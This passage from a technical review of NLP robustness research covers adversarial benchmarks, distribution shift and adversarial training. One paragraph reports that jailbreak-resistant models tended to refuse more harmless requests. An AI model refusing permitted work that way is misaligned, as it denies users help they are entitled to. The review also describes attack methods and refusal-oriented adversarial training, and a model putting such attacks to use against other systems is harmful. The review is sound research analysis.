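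Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that edits can also discourage a model from learning valid features. The original and edited versions have opposite labels, so features the editor left unchanged cannot help the model tell them apart. This is useful when an unchanged feature is a shortcut, but it may equally be a valid feature. Changing "two children" to "three children" would also make the hypothesis about the pizza false, but training only on edits to verbs gives a model no incentive to use the number.

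In their linear model, the label y is 1 or −1. Each example has two valid features, v₁ and v₂, and a shortcut s. For a given y, the average values of these three are yμ₁, yμ₂ and yμₛ. An editor changes v₁ to fit the opposite label and leaves v₂ and s unchanged.

| | Label | Average v₁ | Average v₂ | Average s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | y | yμ₁ | yμ₂ | yμₛ |
| Edited version | −y | −yμ₁ | yμ₂ | yμₛ |
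| Average of label × feature over both | | μ₁ | 0 | 0 |

The valid feature v₂ now has no correlation with the label, just like the shortcut, and least-squares regression gives both a weight of zero.

The loss of v₂ can outweigh the benefit of dropping s. Suppose each feature has a noise variance of 1, μ₁² + μ₂² = 1 and μₛ² = 1. A model's error here is its mean squared difference from an ideal model that uses both valid features and ignores s, measured on test data where s carries no information. A model trained without edits has an error of about 0.17. The error rises to 0.30 if editors change only v₁ and μ₁² is 0.25, and falls to zero if they change both valid features.

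Joshi and He tested the idea by sorting the SNLI edits into types. They trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples. Each set contained either ordinary SNLI pairs or original pairs with edits of one type. They then tested the model on several types of edit.

| Trained on | Tested on replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
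| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on examples with inserted words raised accuracy on that type of edit by about 4 points but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, transferred better to other types of edit. When Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI also improved.

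Training on edited pairs gave higher accuracy on MNLI than training on ordinary pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. In a comparison of two pretrained models, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while the stronger RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

Editing also strengthened a shortcut already present in SNLI, the correlation between negation words in the hypothesis and the contradiction label. On MNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

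### Examples written to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write new hypotheses instead of editing old ones. Writers received a premise and a target label and saw the model's answer to each hypothesis they tried. They continued until the model was wrong or they ran out of attempts, and other people then checked the label of each apparent error. After each round, Nie and colleagues used the added data to train a new model for writers to attack. The resulting data set, known as ANLI, has about 163,000 training pairs from three rounds.

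Each ANLI test set contains only pairs that the model used in that round of data collection misclassified, so a score on it does not estimate how often a model fails on ordinary text. About 9.5% of all collected examples were confirmed model errors.

| Test | RoBERTa without ANLI training | RoBERTa with ANLI training |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 54.0% | 73.8% |
| ANLI round 2 | 24.2% | 48.9% |
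| ANLI round 3 | 22.4% | 44.4% |
| MNLI | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Numbers | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Spelling | 86.2% | 86.3% |

(Random guessing scores 33% on ANLI. The last five rows are from the same family of tests that Liu and colleagues used.)

The extra data improved ANLI scores without lowering the MNLI score. The gains were similar when Nie and colleagues replaced ordinary pairs with ANLI pairs and kept the total fixed, so a larger training set does not explain them. Among the other tests, the largest gain was on numbers. Writers had used numbers to fool the models in 38% of the round 1 examples that Nie and colleagues analysed and 32% of those from round 2. The RoBERTa scores barely changed on the negation and word overlap tests, although Nie and colleagues list both among the tests on which ANLI was particularly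 useful.

Even within ANLI, training on earlier rounds helped little on later ones. BERT scored 28.8% on round 3 without any ANLI training, 29.3% after training on round 1 and 33.4% after training on rounds 1 and 2. It reached 46.1% only after training on round 3 as well. Writers in round 3 were trying to fool RoBERTa, so they had not chosen the examples for BERT's particular errors.

Some of the improvement may come from new shortcuts. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypothesis, without the premise, scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. The full model scored only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher. Nie and colleagues take this small gap as a sign that the test sets are hard. The gap also means that a model could have made most of its gain over guessing in those rounds from the wording of the hypotheses alone.

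Researchers still use HANS and ANLI. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) and *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) use HANS alongside MNLI, and *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes the second round of ANLI among its benchmarks. The scores above come from models from 2019 to 2021 that learned the task mainly from SNLI and MNLI, so they are poor predictors of how a frontier model would score.

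### When a higher clean score goes with a lower shifted score

The BERT runs had equal clean accuracy but unequal robustness. Raising clean accuracy could even lower accuracy on shifted data, though most of the evidence on this concerns images.

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, used only images. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and compared accuracies on 172 pairs of reference and shifted data, drawn from 36 data sets. The relation depended on the pair:

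- On some pairs, the two accuracies rose together along a clear line, as they had for SQuAD models on new text.
- On others, networks with nearly equal reference accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, much like the BERT runs on HANS.
- Sometimes every network did badly on the shifted data, however well it did on the reference data.
- Sometimes the two accuracies had no clear relation.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw shifted accuracy fall systematically as reference accuracy rose. They therefore advised people who want robust models to focus on improving reference accuracy. It was the best predictor of shifted accuracy among the measures they took on reference data, and once they had accounted for it, accuracy under adversarial attack added almost no information.

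Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that shifted accuracy sometimes falls as reference accuracy rises, and argued that earlier studies had missed this because of how they chose their models. Their main experiment used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten pretrained networks, retrained the last layer of each from ten random starting points, and measured accuracy after each of ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher reference accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy.

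The differences in reference accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues trained more classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of reference accuracy, which made the pattern easier to see. As reference accuracy increased, accuracy under shift first rose, then fell.

Choosing models by clean accuracy can hide cases where accuracy on shifted data falls as clean accuracy rises. Suppose a model scores 88%, 91% and 93% on reference data at three points in training, and 66%, 72% and 65% on shifted data. A researcher who selects the version with the best clean score keeps the last one and never sees the 72%. If many training runs behave this way, the chosen models all score near 93% on the reference data, and a plot of them shows a narrow vertical band. Teney and colleagues produced such a band from their own results by plotting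 only the classifiers trained for ten passes and combining all ten networks. It resembled one of the patterns Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

Here accuracy on the shifted data itself falls, which goes further than the loss of effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues observed during fine-tuning. Teney and colleagues show that this can happen even in a linear model. If a feature's relation to the label changes enough between the two data sets, using that feature lowers the loss on the reference data but raises it on the shifted data.

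They found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five further data sets, two of which contain text:

- A small BERT model sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories and then met abstracts from a different period. There was a clear trade-off between accuracy on the two periods.
- Another small BERT model classified online comments as toxic or not. The trade-off was pronounced when the whole model was fine-tuned and minimal when only its last layer was. The second score here was accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments, so this is not a test on a new source.
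- The other two were image sets. The trade-off was clear for birds on misleading backgrounds, but small and limited to the most accurate models for yearbook portraits.

On the fifth dataset, a set of hospital records, the two accuracies mostly rose together. Teney and colleagues also cite another group's results, which show an inverse relationship on three inference benchmarks and a positive one in question answering, where the shifts were milder.

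They do not estimate how common inverse patterns are, and researchers use several of their data sets because the shift is severe. But their results undercut the advice to look only at reference accuracy. In Wenzel and colleagues' own data, accuracy on other shifted data sets predicted accuracy on a new one better than reference accuracy did. This alternative requires labelled examples from at least one source outside the reference data.

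## Adversarial and out-of-domain scores compared on the same language models

Developers have many benchmarks of deliberately altered text but often little labelled text from a new domain. If models that resist altered text also did well in unfamiliar domains, developers could use existing benchmarks to predict performance where they lack labelled text. But Kumar and Mishra describe robustness as a collection of related capabilities that can conflict, and a simple theoretical model of learned features can produce either a positive or a negative correlation between the two kinds of robustness. Among the image networks that Wenzel and colleagues studied, accuracy under attack added almost nothing to clean accuracy as a predictor of out-of-domain accuracy.

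### Benchmarks of altered text

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark by using 14 attack methods to alter five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks are judging whether a film review is favourable (SST-2), whether two questions are duplicates (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether one sentence implies another (MNLI and the much smaller RTE). An attack may turn "foolish" into "fo01ish", swap a word for a near-synonym, restructure a sentence or add a meaningless web address. Other items come from people, including examples from ANLI and AddSent.

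The automatic attacks searched for errors in BERT and RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues kept an altered item only if it also fooled the other models in this group and stayed close to the original. Five people then labelled each remaining item, and at least four had to agree on the original label. Filtering removed about 90% of the attacks' output. The automatic checks removed 60–80%, often because an item failed to fool a second model, and roughly 50–70% of the items that reached human annotators failed. Wang and colleagues describe the removed output as invalid or ambiguous, but failing to fool a second model does not make an item invalid.

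Models with nearly equal scores on the original tasks scored very differently on AdvGLUE. ELECTRA averaged 93.2 on the original tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE, while DeBERTa averaged 92.7 and 60.9.

AdvGLUE++ extends AdvGLUE with more altered items for the same tasks. PromptRobust alters the instruction, for example by replacing "Classify the emotion of this sentence" with "Classify the sentiment of this sentence". Running these fixed collections on a newer model measures how well old attacks transfer to it. An attacker who searched for errors in that model directly would probably find more.

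### ChatGPT in February 2023

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of the two kinds of score in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*. They tested ChatGPT and nine other models on AdvGLUE, the third round of ANLI and two data sets from 2022, which they hoped were too recent for ChatGPT to have seen. One contains product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart. In the other, DDXPlus, the model picks one of 50 diagnoses based on a patient's answers to a doctor's questions.

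ChatGPT made the fewest errors on every altered data set and had the highest or joint-highest F1 on both new ones. Even so, it misjudged 39.9% of the altered film reviews, and its F1 on DDXPlus was only 20.2. (Wang, Hu and colleagues call the first figure an attack success rate. Since they list 50% for random guessing on two-label tasks, it seems to be a plain error rate.)

The other models show no clear pattern. DeBERTa had the highest error rate on the altered film reviews, 66.9%, but tied with ChatGPT for first place on Flipkart. The correlation between accuracy on the altered film reviews and F1 on Flipkart is almost exactly zero across all ten models, but 0.39 without DeBERTa. If removing one model changes the result that much, ten models are too few to tell whether the two scores are related. GPT-J and BLOOM also have identical scores on seven of the eight tests, which may be a copying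 error.

### Four kinds of test on the same fine-tuned models

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) evaluated more than 20 models on a wider range of tests. They fine-tuned 19 of these models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on 13 training sets. To choose the tests, they reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairings of a training set with an out-of-domain or challenge set.

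Gupta and colleagues judged 14 out-of-domain pairings uninformative because, in each, at least one fine-tuned model scored above 90% on the standard test and lost no more than 3 points on the new source. Models trained on MNLI, for instance, did well on SNLI but struggled with DNLI, an inference set built from dialogue. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers will learn little from further work on the 14 pairings, especially as a small model was often enough to solve them. The 3-point allowance is generous at this level, however, since a model that falls from 95% to 92% makes 60% more errors.

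Reading comprehension was far from solved. The best results on each challenge, among models with a SQuAD F1 of at least 85, were as follows:

| Test | What changes | Best F1 | Gap to the same model's SQuAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | A misleading sentence in the passage | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| NewsQA | News articles and new questions | 66.6 | 24.9 |
| NaturalQuestions | Questions from another collection | 66.5 | 26.4 |

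A model could therefore do fairly well under AddSent and still lose many points on another data set. People also score about 10 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, so the gaps do not measure fragility alone.

CheckLists are sets of simple tests, each for one skill that a task requires. One CheckList item in AdvGLUE asks for Tony's profession, given a sentence stating that Tony and Marilyn were both executives and that Marilyn is now an assistant. A model has to recognise that the sentence answers the question about Tony, even though the only change concerns Marilyn. In other CheckList tests, the input is edited, and the model must give the same answer if the edit is harmless and a different one if it is meaningful.

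Gupta and colleagues applied 53 such tests to the models they had trained to spot duplicate questions. All 19 models scored above 89% on the standard test, but the lowest average CheckList accuracy was 51%. Every model scored below 95% on more than half of the tests and below 60% on at least 15% of them. Larger models generally did better, though smaller ones sometimes beat them on individual tests, and two newer 13-billion-parameter models did not improve on the best result.

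A contrast set consists of an example and a few minimally edited versions, usually with different right answers. A film review might read "slow, but never dull" in one version and "slow, and always dull" in another. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. This is like worst-case accuracy, except that the right answer usually changes between versions. Gupta and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model, which had been trained on nearly all the tasks involved. Its consistency was well below its accuracy on the original examples in every data set, though part of that gap arises, as with paraphrases, simply because the model must get every version right. Asking it to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any data set.

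### Why high attack success rates can mislead

Gupta and colleagues also ran five automatic attacks on models trained on MNLI or on AGNews, a dataset of news articles labeled by topic. The usual attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues counted a success only if the edit also did not change which answer was correct and a detector accepted the altered text as genuine.

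GPT-4 classified whether the right answer had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10–20%. For three of the five attacks, it labeled the answer as changed in about 40% of altered MNLI items on average, and the share was higher for the BAE attack. The detector was a BERT model trained to distinguish unaltered text from the output of one attack, TextFooler. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of unaltered MNLI items and 0.8% of news articles.

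Under the stricter definition, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words and was not used to train the detector, fell by 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 points on news articles.

These figures reflect both a correction to the measurement, which discards items whose right answer has changed, and a defence, which adds a detector to the system. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and an attacker who knew about it could search for text that fools both it and the classifier. The fall to 6% is therefore good evidence that TextFooler is weak, as Gupta and colleagues conclude about current attacks, but poor evidence that GPT-2 XL is robust.

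### Two repairs tried on both problems

Gupta and colleagues did not calculate whether models that did well on one kind of test also did well on another. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang and three colleagues approached the question through repairs. They tested Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Mixtral-8x7b on two sets of altered text and on Flipkart and DDXPlus, then applied two methods that clean up the input before the model answers:

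- The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) is a defence against attacks. The model looks for suspicious words, rewrites the text without them, compares the two versions and repeats this if necessary. It then answers and checks its answer.
- In-Context Rewriting (ICR) is a remedy for unfamiliar text. The model sees examples of familiar text and rewrites the new input in the same style. For altered text, Yang and colleagues gave it examples of altered inputs and asked it to correct the alterations.

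| Data set | Method | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust | None | 70.7% | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| | AHP | 61.5% | 58.3% | 85.5% |
| | ICR | 70.3% | 80.9% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | None | 44.1% | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| | AHP | 45.3% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| | ICR | 51.7% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Flipkart | None | 71.3% | 75.7% | 80.7% |
| | AHP | 77.3% | 80.5% | 84.7% |
| | ICR | 67.3% | 75.2% | 85.0% |
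| DDXPlus | None | 14.0% | 21.0% | 37.0% |
| | AHP | 13.5% | 19.5% | 43.6% |
| | ICR | 60.0% | 16.0% | 41.0% |

(Two Llama2-7b figures are probably misprints. Accuracy and recall agree almost exactly elsewhere in the Flipkart and DDXPlus results, but the recall for the first Flipkart figure is 81.3% and for the last DDXPlus figure 16.0%.)

With those two figures corrected, AHP raised accuracy in two of six comparisons on altered text, which it was designed for, and in three of six on the new domains. ICR raised accuracy in three of six comparisons on each. Neither method worked reliably even on the problem it was designed for, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a method that works on one problem would also help with the other.

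Some gains were also narrow. Mixtral improved on PromptRobust with AHP only because its accuracy on one of the five attack types rose from 48.8% to 86.0%. Its average on the other four fell from 88.0% to 85.4%. The clearest gain in a new domain was on DDXPlus, where a version of AHP with prompts rewritten for unfamiliar text raised Mixtral's score from 37.0% to 60.0% but lowered Llama2-7b's from 14.0% to 5.1%.

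Rewriting can also change a text's meaning. Yang and colleagues noticed that the models often gave sentences a more neutral or positive tone when the original was not explicitly negative, which is a serious fault when the task is to judge sentiment.

### What the three correlations measure

Yang and colleagues report a neutral correlation between adversarial and out-of-domain robustness for Llama2-7b, a negative one for Llama2-13b and a positive one for Mixtral. They rescaled the accuracies on each data set so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1, then paired each set of altered text with each new domain. They use "correlation" to mean the slope of a line fitted through the points for one model.

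Each point is thus a method applied to a pair of data sets, and the slope shows whether methods that helped this model on altered text also helped it in new domains. It does not show whether models that handle altered text better also do better in new domains. Before any repair, Mixtral scored higher than Llama2-7b on all four data sets (or on three, if the Flipkart figure is a misprint), which hints at a positive relation between models even though the slope within Llama2-7b was flat.

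The slopes are also based on very little data. The three rows per data set shown above, taken alone, give a slope near 0 for Llama2-7b, with or without the corrections, about −0.6 for Llama2-13b and only 0.1 for Mixtral. Each slope comes from 12 points, but these reuse the same 12 accuracies in different pairings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the negative result depends heavily on AHP's poor results on PromptRobust.

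Rescaling makes small differences look large. DDXPlus has 100 items, so the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/100), and the 95% margin is about ±10 points at a score of 50% and ±8 at 20%. Llama2-13b scored 21.0%, 19.5% and 16.0% on DDXPlus. Chance could easily produce these differences, but rescaling turns the scores into 1, 0.7 and 0, so their 5-point spread counts as much as the 22.6-point spread on PromptRobust.

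### How clean accuracy can create a correlation

Comparing many models avoids these problems, but a model that is better at a task in general will usually score higher on both altered and unfamiliar text. The two scores then rise together even if nothing specific to robustness links them. If clean accuracy correlates at 0.9 with each score, and the remaining variation in the two scores is unrelated, the scores will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

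The remedy is to predict each score from clean accuracy and correlate the residuals, the amounts by which models beat or miss the predictions. A residual on unfamiliar text is the model's effective robustness, and the other residual is its counterpart for altered text. Four imaginary models show how much this can matter:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Altered text | New domain | Residual, altered text | Residual, new domain |
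|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 33% | 47% | +3 | −3 |
| B | 60% | 27% | 53% | −3 | +3 |
| C | 80% | 53% | 67% | +3 | −3 |
| D | 80% | 47% | 73% | −3 | +3 |

Models that score higher on altered text also tend to score higher in the new domain, with a correlation of 0.83 between the raw scores. After controlling for clean accuracy, the residuals have a correlation of −1, so among models of equal clean accuracy, the one that does better on altered text always does worse in the new domain.

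One can get the same result without computing residuals. If r with subscripts a, o and c denotes the correlations between altered-text, out-of-domain and clean scores, the correlation of the residuals is

(r_ao − r_ac · r_oc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_oc²))

This is better applied on the logit or probit scale when scores span a wide range. The clean score should also come from a large test of the same task, because if a small test happens to underrate a model, both predictions will be too low and both residuals too high, which raises the correlation between the residuals.

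### Scores for 42 models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models on safety, security and privacy, and published scores for 42 of them on both altered text and what it calls out-of-distribution text. Most are open models. The proprietary ones include smaller versions such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

Models that resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to extract harmful answers, tended to refuse more harmless requests (the correlation between resistance and willingness to answer these requests was −0.39). Privacy was nearly unrelated to most other scores. The privacy score fell from 91.1 for GPT-4o to 69.4 for GPT-5 mini while the overall score rose by 3.8 points, although this compares a full-sized model with a smaller one.

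The adversarial and out-of-domain scores showed no trade-off. Their correlation was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83), and Deniz and colleagues suggest that better core capabilities raise both. The adversarial score used altered text from AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. The out-of-domain score used reviews rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry or tweets, or altered with typing errors and similar changes. Because these reviews are edits of existing examples, the out-of-domain score measures average perturbed accuracy, not accuracy under natural shift.

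Two models have an outsized influence on the correlation. Both were distilled from DeepSeek's R1, meaning that they were trained on the stronger model's output. Llama3.1-8B scored 56.9% on altered text and 79.4% on rewritten reviews, while its distilled version scored 2.6% and 10.0%. Deniz and colleagues attribute the drop to training only on R1's text and never on the distilled model's own attempts. This would make the distilled model overconfident, so that a small change in the input could flip its answer. As evidence, they report that its internal representations of altered reviews had almost nothing in common with those of the original (average similarity 0.09, against 0.83 after another kind of distillation).

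Guessing would score 50% on reviews with two possible labels, so brittleness alone can hardly explain a score of 10%. It seems more likely that the model often failed to give a valid answer, perhaps because its reasoning exceeded the 2,048-token limit. Scores on the unaltered reviews would help settle this, but Deniz and colleagues do not report them. Another model distilled from R1, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6% and 86.4%, so R1 distillation does not by itself cause the collapse.

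The missing clean scores also prevent a proper residual analysis. An appendix refers to AdvGLUE as "clean conditions", but its items are altered or adversarial too. The nearest substitute for a clean score is the hallucination score, an average over seven tests of factual accuracy and faithfulness to a source. It reflects general ability only roughly and comes from different tasks, so adjusting for it probably removes too little of the shared component.

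| Models included | Correlation between the two robustness scores | After removing the hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Without the two collapsed models | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Also without Llama3.2-1B | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Llama3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model in the comparison, scored 49.2% on rewritten reviews, about what guessing would give. Without these three models, the correlation is 0.17, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 39 models. For example, Llama3.2-3B and Gemma3-12B scored similarly on rewritten reviews, at 86.2% and 85.5%, but scored 43.9% and 68.6% on altered text.

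The relation also depends on which altered task one looks at. Deniz and colleagues published separate AdvGLUE++ scores for 20 of the models, and these have the following correlations with the score on rewritten reviews:

| Altered task in AdvGLUE++ | Correlation with rewritten reviews |
|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (SST-2) | 0.90 |
| Inference, small set (RTE) | 0.74 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.11 |
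| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | −0.01 |
| Inference, large set (MNLI) | −0.18 |

The correlation is highest where both tests involve judging reviews. RTE is an exception that the shared task doesn't explain, and the smaller correlations are uncertain because there are only 20 models from a few families. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.1% on rewritten reviews and only 27.6% on altered MNLI pairs, while Qwen3.5-4B scored 82.4% on the reviews and 60.2% on the pairs. A developer who used the review scores to choose between these two models for inference on altered text would have picked the less accurate model.

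## How far the gains of adversarial training carry over

Developers who want a model to withstand attacks can train it on attacked inputs. This usually raises accuracy under the attack used in training, but the benefit is much less certain for other attacks or for text from a new source. Question-answering models trained with RXF and FreeLB, two methods of roughly this kind, still followed the ordinary trend between accuracy on familiar text and accuracy on text from new sources. Part of the reason is that adversarial training optimises performance on the altered inputs used in training.

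### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the model f with the lowest average loss on examples (x, y) from a data distribution D. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

min over f of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

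- T is a set of transformations that change the input but not its right answer, y. Applying all of them to x gives the perturbation set of x.
- L(f(t(x)), y) is the model's loss on one altered input.
- The inner maximum is the attacker's move, which picks the alteration with the highest loss.
- E averages that highest loss over the examples.
- The outer minimum is the developer's move, which adjusts the model to bring the average down.

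The average is the adversarial risk that Uesato and colleagues defined, the counterpart of worst-case accuracy. Training only approximates it, because the search for a harmful alteration may not find the most harmful one, and the average covers a finite training set instead of every input the model might receive. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) call the average over the training set the empirical robust risk and the average over the whole distribution the population robust risk. They argue that research has concentrated on better searches and neglected the gap between these two averages.

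The inner maximum is much easier to approximate for images than for text. An image attacker is typically allowed to change each pixel by a small amount. Any change within that range gives a valid image and almost certainly keeps the right label, and the gradient gives the direction to move in. Text has none of these advantages, because there is no word 1% of the way from "good" to "great", and replacing a single word can reverse the right answer.

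One way to generate adversarial training examples is to search through real replacement words, which requires running the model many times. Another is to shift the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, as FreeLB does. This takes far less compute, but the shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any text that someone could type.

Chat models also need a different training goal from classifiers. A classifier should keep its label when the input changes slightly, whereas a chat model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. Hu and colleagues therefore train the model to make a refusal more likely and a harmful answer less likely while an attack alters its embeddings.

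In every version, the developer has to choose T before training. Zaremba and colleagues consider this the fundamental weakness of the approach, because nobody can list all the attacks people will later invent.

### A model with two features

A small example shows how adversarial training can help or harm accuracy under a distribution shift. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and the model's input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The core feature x₁ has mean y in every distribution. The shortcut x₂ has mean 1.5y in the training data. Both have independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1.

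A linear model predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Multiplying this sum by y gives a quantity that is positive whenever the prediction is right. It has mean w₁ + 1.5w₂ and standard deviation √(w₁² + w₂²), so

clean accuracy = Φ((w₁ + 1.5w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of z. The fraction is largest when the weights are proportional to the means, here (1, 1.5). It then equals √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.803, and clean accuracy is 96.4%.

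If an attacker can move each feature by up to 0.9 and both weights are positive, the most harmful move is to push both features 0.9 towards the wrong label. This reduces the means from 1 and 1.5 to 0.1 and 0.6 and leaves the noise unchanged. By the same argument as before, the best weights are proportional to the reduced means, (0.1, 0.6). Adversarial training in this model is therefore equivalent to ordinary training on data whose means have each shrunk by 0.9.

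In the table, the shift reverses the shortcut, so that its mean is −1.5y, and there is no attacker.

| Test | Means, for y = 1 | Ordinary weights (1, 1.5) | Robust weights (0.1, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 and 1.5 | Φ(1.803) = 96.4% | Φ(1.644) = 95.0% |
| Under attack | 0.1 and 0.6 | Φ(0.555) = 71.0% | Φ(0.608) = 72.8% |
| Shortcut reversed | 1 and −1.5 | Φ(−0.693) = 24.4% | Φ(−1.315) = 9.4% |

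For example, the last entry comes from (0.1 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.5) / √(0.1² + 0.6²) = −0.8 / 0.608 = −1.315.

Adversarial training raises accuracy under attack by 1.8 points but lowers accuracy under the shift by 15 points. The attacker can remove 90% of the core feature's mean but only 60% of the shortcut's, so the shortcut becomes relatively more useful, and its weight rises from 1.5 to 6 times that of the core feature.

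If the core feature has mean 1.5 and the shortcut has mean 1, clean and adversarial accuracy are the same as before. But with the shortcut reversed, adversarial training now raises accuracy from 75.6% to 90.6%, because the robust model puts most of its weight on the core feature. Measuring only clean and adversarial accuracy would therefore not distinguish the two cases.

The first case also leaves little room for a compromise. A model that used only the core feature would score 84.1% both before and after the reversal, but 54.0% under attack. Adversarial training favours features that are large compared with the attacker's budget, which may or may not be shortcuts.

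### The trade-off in image models

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derived a similar result for linear regression. If the attacker's changes are limited for each feature separately, as in the example, adversarial training increases reliance on shortcuts only when the shortcuts are larger in scale than the core features. If the limit is on the combined size of all the changes, reliance on shortcuts increases regardless of their relative scale. Using more features then forces the attacker to spread the total change more thinly, so even a weak shortcut helps.

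They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained with a limit on an attack's combined change to the image and ten with a limit on its change to each pixel. One test used objects pasted onto new backgrounds and compared accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own category with accuracy on random ones. The gap was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained with the combined limit and in five of the ten trained with the per-pixel limit. In the most extreme case they describe, an adversarially trained network lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

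The effect of adversarial training also depended on the type of shift. Because adversarial training lowers ordinary ImageNet accuracy, Moayeri and colleagues looked at the ratio of accuracy on shifted images to accuracy on ordinary ones. Under blur, noise and similar corruptions, which affect objects and backgrounds alike, the ratio was roughly constant across networks. On ObjectNet, where the backgrounds and positions are unusual, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training can also help under some shifts, as shown by the gain that Taori and colleagues saw on paintings and sculptures.

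Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a setting close to the two-feature example. Their shortcut agrees with the label in only some of the training examples and in half of the test examples. To keep the mathematics manageable, they train one classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the result. Real adversarial training keeps updating the perturbations, but their simulations of it gave similar results.

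When the shortcut agreed with the label in nearly all training examples, perturbing each feature by a fixed amount helped under the shift only if the core feature separated the labels more clearly than the shortcut did. This matches the example, where accuracy on the same kind of balanced test falls from 60.4% to 52.2% when the shortcut is stronger and rises from 86.0% to 92.8% when the core feature is stronger. With a more moderate correlation, the perturbations helped over a broad range of feature strengths. The trade-off therefore occurs only under some conditions, and for text it is hard to tell which features are large compared with an attacker's budget.

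### Adversarial accuracy on shifted images

A distribution shift can also lower adversarial accuracy. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this for 706 image models, nearly all adversarially trained. They attacked the models on photographs from new collections and on corrupted images, using the kind of attack the models had trained against. They also tested other kinds of attack on the original images.

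Adversarial accuracy fell by an average of 18 to 27 points on new and corrupted images, depending on the training data and the kind of attack. Under unfamiliar attacks, it fell by 18 to 42 points. The model that ranked first on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had an adversarial accuracy of 70.8% on the original images, 44.5% on new and corrupted ones, and 35.8% under unfamiliar attacks.

These losses were quite predictable. For CIFAR-10 models trained with a limit per pixel, a straight line through the models' scores gave the following fits:

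| Change from the original attack test | Points gained per extra point on the original test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from other collections | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Similar attacks with a larger or different limit | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Other attacks, such as recolouring | 0.37 | 0.62 |

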